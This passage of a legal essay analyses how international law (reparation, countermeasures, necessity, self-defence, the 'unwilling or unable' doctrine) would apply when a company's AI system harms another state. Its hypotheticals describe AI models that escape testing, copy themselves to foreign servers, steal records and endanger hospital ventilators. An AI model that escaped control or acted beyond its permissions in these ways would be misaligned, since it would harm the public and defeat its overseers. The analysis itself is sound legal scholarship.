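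The injury must not be too remote from the breach. The Commission did not settle on one test for remoteness, but it mentioned directness, foreseeability, whether state organs caused the harm deliberately, and whether the broken rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm. An injured state must also act reasonably to limit its losses. If D knew which flaw the model was using and left it open for another month, it could not recover the losses that fixing it would have prevented.

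A state that only failed to prevent the harm may still owe full compensation. The Court awarded Britain everything it claimed from Albania, although someone else had laid the mines, and the Commission found no support in international practice for reducing reparation because a private person also caused the harm. But the injured state must first prove that the failure was a cause of the harm. Bosnia could not do so in 2007 and received no compensation.

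### Uncertain proof and the award against Uganda

A later judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), is more helpful to injured states. Ugandan troops occupied Ituri, a district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, during the war that began in 1998. In 2005 the Court held Uganda responsible for its own forces' abuses and for failing, as the occupying power, to prevent abuses by others. The two governments could not agree on reparation, so the Court set the amount in the 2022 judgment.

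Uganda relied on the 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment to argue that the Congo had to prove that proper vigilance would have prevented the damage. The judges disagreed, saying that the earlier judgment concerned the Genocide Convention, whereas this case concerned an occupation, and that the causal link required may vary with the rule a state has broken. In Ituri, which Uganda occupied, Uganda had to show that a particular injury did not result from its failure. Outside Ituri, the Congo had to prove its case in the usual way.

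An injured state could ask a court to apply the Ituri rule to AI, but the court would probably refuse. The state could argue, with some force, that a government controls its own territory at least as firmly as an occupying army controls someone else's. However, an occupier has a special duty to protect the population, and Corfu Channel held that control over territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof.

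The Court's approach to the size of the loss is easier to apply here. The evidence suggested that Uganda owed reparation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths, and that between 100,000 and 500,000 people had been displaced in Ituri. The Court said it could, exceptionally, award a "global sum" within the range the evidence indicated, taking account of fairness. It did not require a name for each victim or details of each building, and it required less proof at the reparation stage than it had for responsibility.

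The Court awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for natural resources. The total of $325 million, payable in five yearly instalments, was about 3 per cent of the more than $11 billion the Congo had asked for. Other bodies that accepted weaker proof in mass claims had lowered their awards to allow for the uncertainty, and the Court said it would do the same.

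A global sum could help if an AI system disrupted hundreds of clinics and nobody could reconstruct every cancelled appointment. It makes up for poor evidence about the amount of harm, but is available only if the evidence leaves no doubt that the host state's wrongful act caused a substantial injury.

The Court awarded the Congo nothing for damage to its national electricity company or its military property, because a government could have been expected to produce better evidence about bodies so close to it. D should therefore keep careful records of what its public hospital lost. The Court also rejected a claim for damage to the Congolese economy as a whole, so a claim for lost confidence in D's digital services would probably fail too.

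### When several host states contributed

Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may invoke the responsibility of each but may not recover more than its total loss. A state that pays may be able to seek a contribution from the others.

Article 47 would apply if A and C had run the model together as a joint government project. If each state only failed to stop a private company's model, Article 47 does not apply, because the states committed separate wrongful acts that contributed to the same damage.

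Suppose the hospital lost €40 million. A could have prevented the escape by requiring an offline test, and C could have prevented the whole loss by disconnecting its server in time. D has a good argument that A and C each owe the full €40 million, though D could keep only €40 million in total. If C learned of the attack after half the loss had occurred, C would owe at most the other half. If the copy in B separately stole tax records, neither A nor C would have to pay for that identifiable injury unless its own failure also caused it.

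The law is less settled when the damage cannot be divided among those responsible. In the Uganda judgment, the International Court of Justice said that one state may sometimes have to compensate for all of it, while in other situations the responsible parties should each bear a part. The court gave no general test for distinguishing these situations. The textbook chapter *State Responsibility* records the criticism that the ILC Articles contain little on states that together cause an indivisible injury.

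The injured state can sometimes sue one responsible state without suing the others. Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. The Court allowed the case to proceed, and Australia later settled. Britain and New Zealand then contributed to the payments. D could likewise start with the host state that has the most money or the worst record, provided the Court would not first have to decide whether an absent state had broken the law.

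### Finding a court and getting the evidence

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. The Congo could sue Uganda because both had already made declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its declaration during the Nicaragua case, and China has none. Australia therefore could not bring the Medicare dispute before the Court unless the United States agreed or some treaty between them covered it.

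States sometimes agree to arbitration after the event, as Britain did over the Alabama and Canada did over the Trail smelter. The UN General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what host states owe in general, as it did on climate change. An opinion would not produce an award, but it might settle whether the duty to prevent covers AI systems, which would be more useful to most governments than a judgment about one intrusion.

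Even if a court can hear the case, the injured state has to get evidence that others hold. The company has the logs, and it may refuse to share them or have already deleted them. The host state can usually compel the company to hand them over, but the injured state cannot. The judges may apply the burden of proof flexibly where the other side is better placed to establish a fact, but they will not presume that missing evidence would have supported the injured state's case.

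Evidence of what officials knew is even harder to get, because the host state may treat its reports on AI models as secret. The Court has not been very strict with states that withhold evidence as secret. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, and the Court declined to draw adverse conclusions from the refusal.

The Court gives more weight to evidence made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and treats material "specially prepared" for a case with caution. An engineer's message from the night of the intrusion would therefore be more persuasive than a rerun of the model two years later. The rerun could still help, as a night-time test with a motor ship did in Corfu Channel, especially if experts appointed by the Court carried it out.

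The Court gives particular attention to statements that go against the interests of the state making them. OpenAI's admissions to the Australian parliament do not count as such statements in a case against the United States, because they come from a company. They are good evidence that the intrusion happened, but not of what the US government knew.

No fixed time limit applies to claims between states, and a state that has given notice of its claim does not usually lose it by waiting. But delay can make a claim harder to prove. The Congo filed its case in 1999 and received its award more than 22 years later, and the judges remarked on how hard it had become to establish the facts. A government could notify the host state now, ask it to preserve the logs, and decide later whether to go further.

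### Measures without a court

An injured state can always respond with retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but break no obligation. It might withdraw voluntary aid, recall its ambassador or, if its trade agreements allow, stop buying the company's models. It does not have to prove that the host state did anything wrong.

States have often preferred to respond without making a legal claim. After the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which experts estimated cost $80 million in direct damage alone, the United States publicly blamed North Korea and imposed financial sanctions, but never called the hack a breach of international law (Crootof 2018, *International Cybertorts*). Crootof thinks states avoid such statements partly because the precedent might limit their own operations. Crootof proposes a form of liability for serious cross-border cyber harm that would let states claim compensation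 without alleging wrongdoing.

**Countermeasures** go further, because the injured state suspends an obligation it owes to the responsible state. Suppose D traces the attack on its hospital to C and asks C to disconnect the server. C refuses, saying that the data centre is an important taxpayer. C accepts that it has a duty to prevent such harm, so its refusal is almost certainly a breach.

The injured state (D) must first call on the responsible state (C) to stop the breach and make reparation. It must then notify C that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. It can do all this in one letter. If waiting would defeat its rights, D may take urgent measures before giving notice. For example, it could temporarily freeze C's government deposits if C were about to move them abroad.

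The measure D chooses need not relate to computers. D could, for example, suspend the landing rights it owes C's state airline under an air transport agreement. D may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or the inviolability of C's diplomats, or ignore a procedure for settling the dispute. The measure should be as reversible as possible. Private companies in C may lose business as a side effect, but D may not suspend obligations it owes to other states.

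The measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. In a dispute over air routes, an arbitral tribunal allowed the United States to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles after France had blocked an American airline's change of aircraft in London. The American measure cost more than the French one, but an important principle was at stake. The International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was a disproportionate response to Hungary's abandonment of a joint dam project. Suspending some flights while surgeons cannot operate would probably be proportionate, but closing D's airspace to C for a year over some copied statistics would not.

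D must restore the landing rights once C disconnects the server and makes reparation. D must also suspend its measures if the attack has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can give a binding decision. If C has paid compensation and only an apology is missing, D would find it very hard to justify continuing its measures, because countermeasures are meant to induce compliance, not to punish.

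D might prefer to disable the server from abroad. This is harder to justify as a countermeasure, because D would be doing what C was obliged to do instead of inducing C to do it. D could argue that it was an urgent step to preserve its rights, or that it would show C that refusing was pointless. Blocking the server's connection for a few days would be easier to defend than erasing the server, which is irreversible and might destroy evidence and other customers' data.

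The greatest risk is that D is wrong about the law or the facts. A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk, even if it honestly believes that the other state has broken an obligation. If C had never accepted a duty to prevent cyber harm and a court later agreed that it had none, D's suspension of landing rights would itself be a wrongful act. The uncertainty about that duty therefore matters more for countermeasures than for a diplomatic complaint, which has few consequences for D if it is mistaken.

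### Necessity

An injured state may plead necessity even if the host state has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25, breaking an obligation must have been the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the state owed the obligation or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation excludes the plea.

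In 1967 the oil tanker Torrey Canyon, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil after other attempts to limit the damage failed. The International Law Commission used the bombing as an example of necessity. The case resembles an AI emergency in that a private company's property was causing the danger and the state of registration had done nothing wrong.

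Suppose the copy in B is about to shut down the ventilators in a second hospital, and nobody in B's government or at the hosting company answers the phone. D could cut off the server remotely and plead necessity, even though B has had no chance to act and so has breached no duty. If the hosting company had an emergency line that D did not try, the plea would fail because D had another way to prevent the harm.

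The danger must also be real and near. Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning the dam project, but the International Court of Justice found the environmental dangers too uncertain and too distant. A government could not use the plea to justify disabling every foreign server running a model that might escape one day. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may have to compensate for material loss, so D might have to pay the other customers whose websites it took offline.

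### When an AI system's act could be an armed attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter permits force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice used "scale and effects" to distinguish armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser ones such as a mere frontier incident.

If a military AI system run by A shut down D's power grid in winter and hundreds of people died, the scale and effects could well be sufficient for an armed attack. Nothing known about the 2026 intrusions comes close to this. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, accepts that a cyberattack could in theory be an armed attack, but quotes other scholars' view that few if any known cyberattacks have even amounted to a use of force.

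It is less clear whether a state can commit an armed attack by accident. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the Court considered whether Iran had aimed at the United States, and noted the lack of evidence that Iran had laid a mine intending to hit American ships. If A had set its system to defend a network and the system attacked the grid on its own, A could argue that this was a serious wrong but not an armed attack. D's force would in any case have to be necessary and proportionate, and it would not be necessary if A had already shut the system down and offered help.

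A state's failure to prevent the harm is not itself an armed attack. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes sending armed bands to attack another state, or "substantial involvement therein". An injured state might argue that a host government is substantially involved if it knowingly lets a dangerous laboratory keep operating.

The Nicaragua judgment makes this very difficult. The Court used the UN definition to explain what counts as an armed attack, but held that supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support is not one, although it could be an unlawful use of force or intervention. Judges Schwebel and Jennings thought this too narrow. But even on their view a state has to take some part in the violence, and a ministry that neglects to inspect an AI company does far less than a government that arms rebels.

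The Court took a similar approach in its 2005 judgment against Uganda, which had claimed self-defence against rebels based in the Congo. It rejected the claim because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congo. It did not decide whether a state may ever use force against a large attack by a private group that no state controls.

The answer could change if the host state, C, adopted the attack as its own, as Iran did with the hostage-taking. D would then have an argument for self-defence if the later harm was serious enough.

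### The "unwilling or unable" claim

Some governments claim a right to use force on another state's territory if a private group operating there has carried out an armed attack and the state is unwilling or unable to stop it, even if the state was not behind the attack. The United States made this argument in 2014 for its strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria.

Terranova cites a survey by Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks that counted ten states as having expressly endorsed the claim at some point, including Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The ten also include Russia, which relied on it in 2002 but opposed its use in Syria. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected to the strikes there.

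Terranova writes about armed groups that use AI as a weapon, for example by launching a swarm of drones at crowds. Many poor states could not stop such a group, so the word "unable" would expose them to foreign force merely because they lacked technology. Terranova would therefore remove the word and let a victim state use force only if the territorial state refused both to deal with the threat and to accept enough help. If states keep the word, Terranova would at least expect the victim state to provide evidence that it could deal with the threat better.

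The proposal protects poor states less than it seems to. If the victim state decides that the help its neighbour accepted has not worked, it may take further action without the neighbour's consent. The neighbour's inability can therefore justify action at a later stage, and the victim state still decides whether the test of inability is met.

Opponents of the whole claim object that the injured state judges for itself whether the territorial state was unwilling or unable, and no outside body has to check. They also rely on the UN Charter's protection of sovereignty and territorial integrity. The claim's historical basis is also weak, because it comes largely from the law of neutrality, which governs wars between states. Endorsements by a few governments do not create a customary rule when other governments reject it.

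The claim fits an escaped AI system even less well, because it requires an armed attack by a private group, and a company that loses control of a model in a test has not set out to attack anyone. Bombing a data centre would also be a poor way to stop software that may have copied itself elsewhere, and it could kill staff and destroy the records of thousands of unrelated customers. Disconnecting the server would usually achieve more, and if D could do that from abroad, D would find it hard to show that force was necessary.

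Governments that support the claim also have a practical reason to be careful about extending it to AI. The United States is one of its strongest supporters and hosts many of the leading AI companies. If inability to control a private AI system were enough to justify force, other states could use the same argument against American territory.
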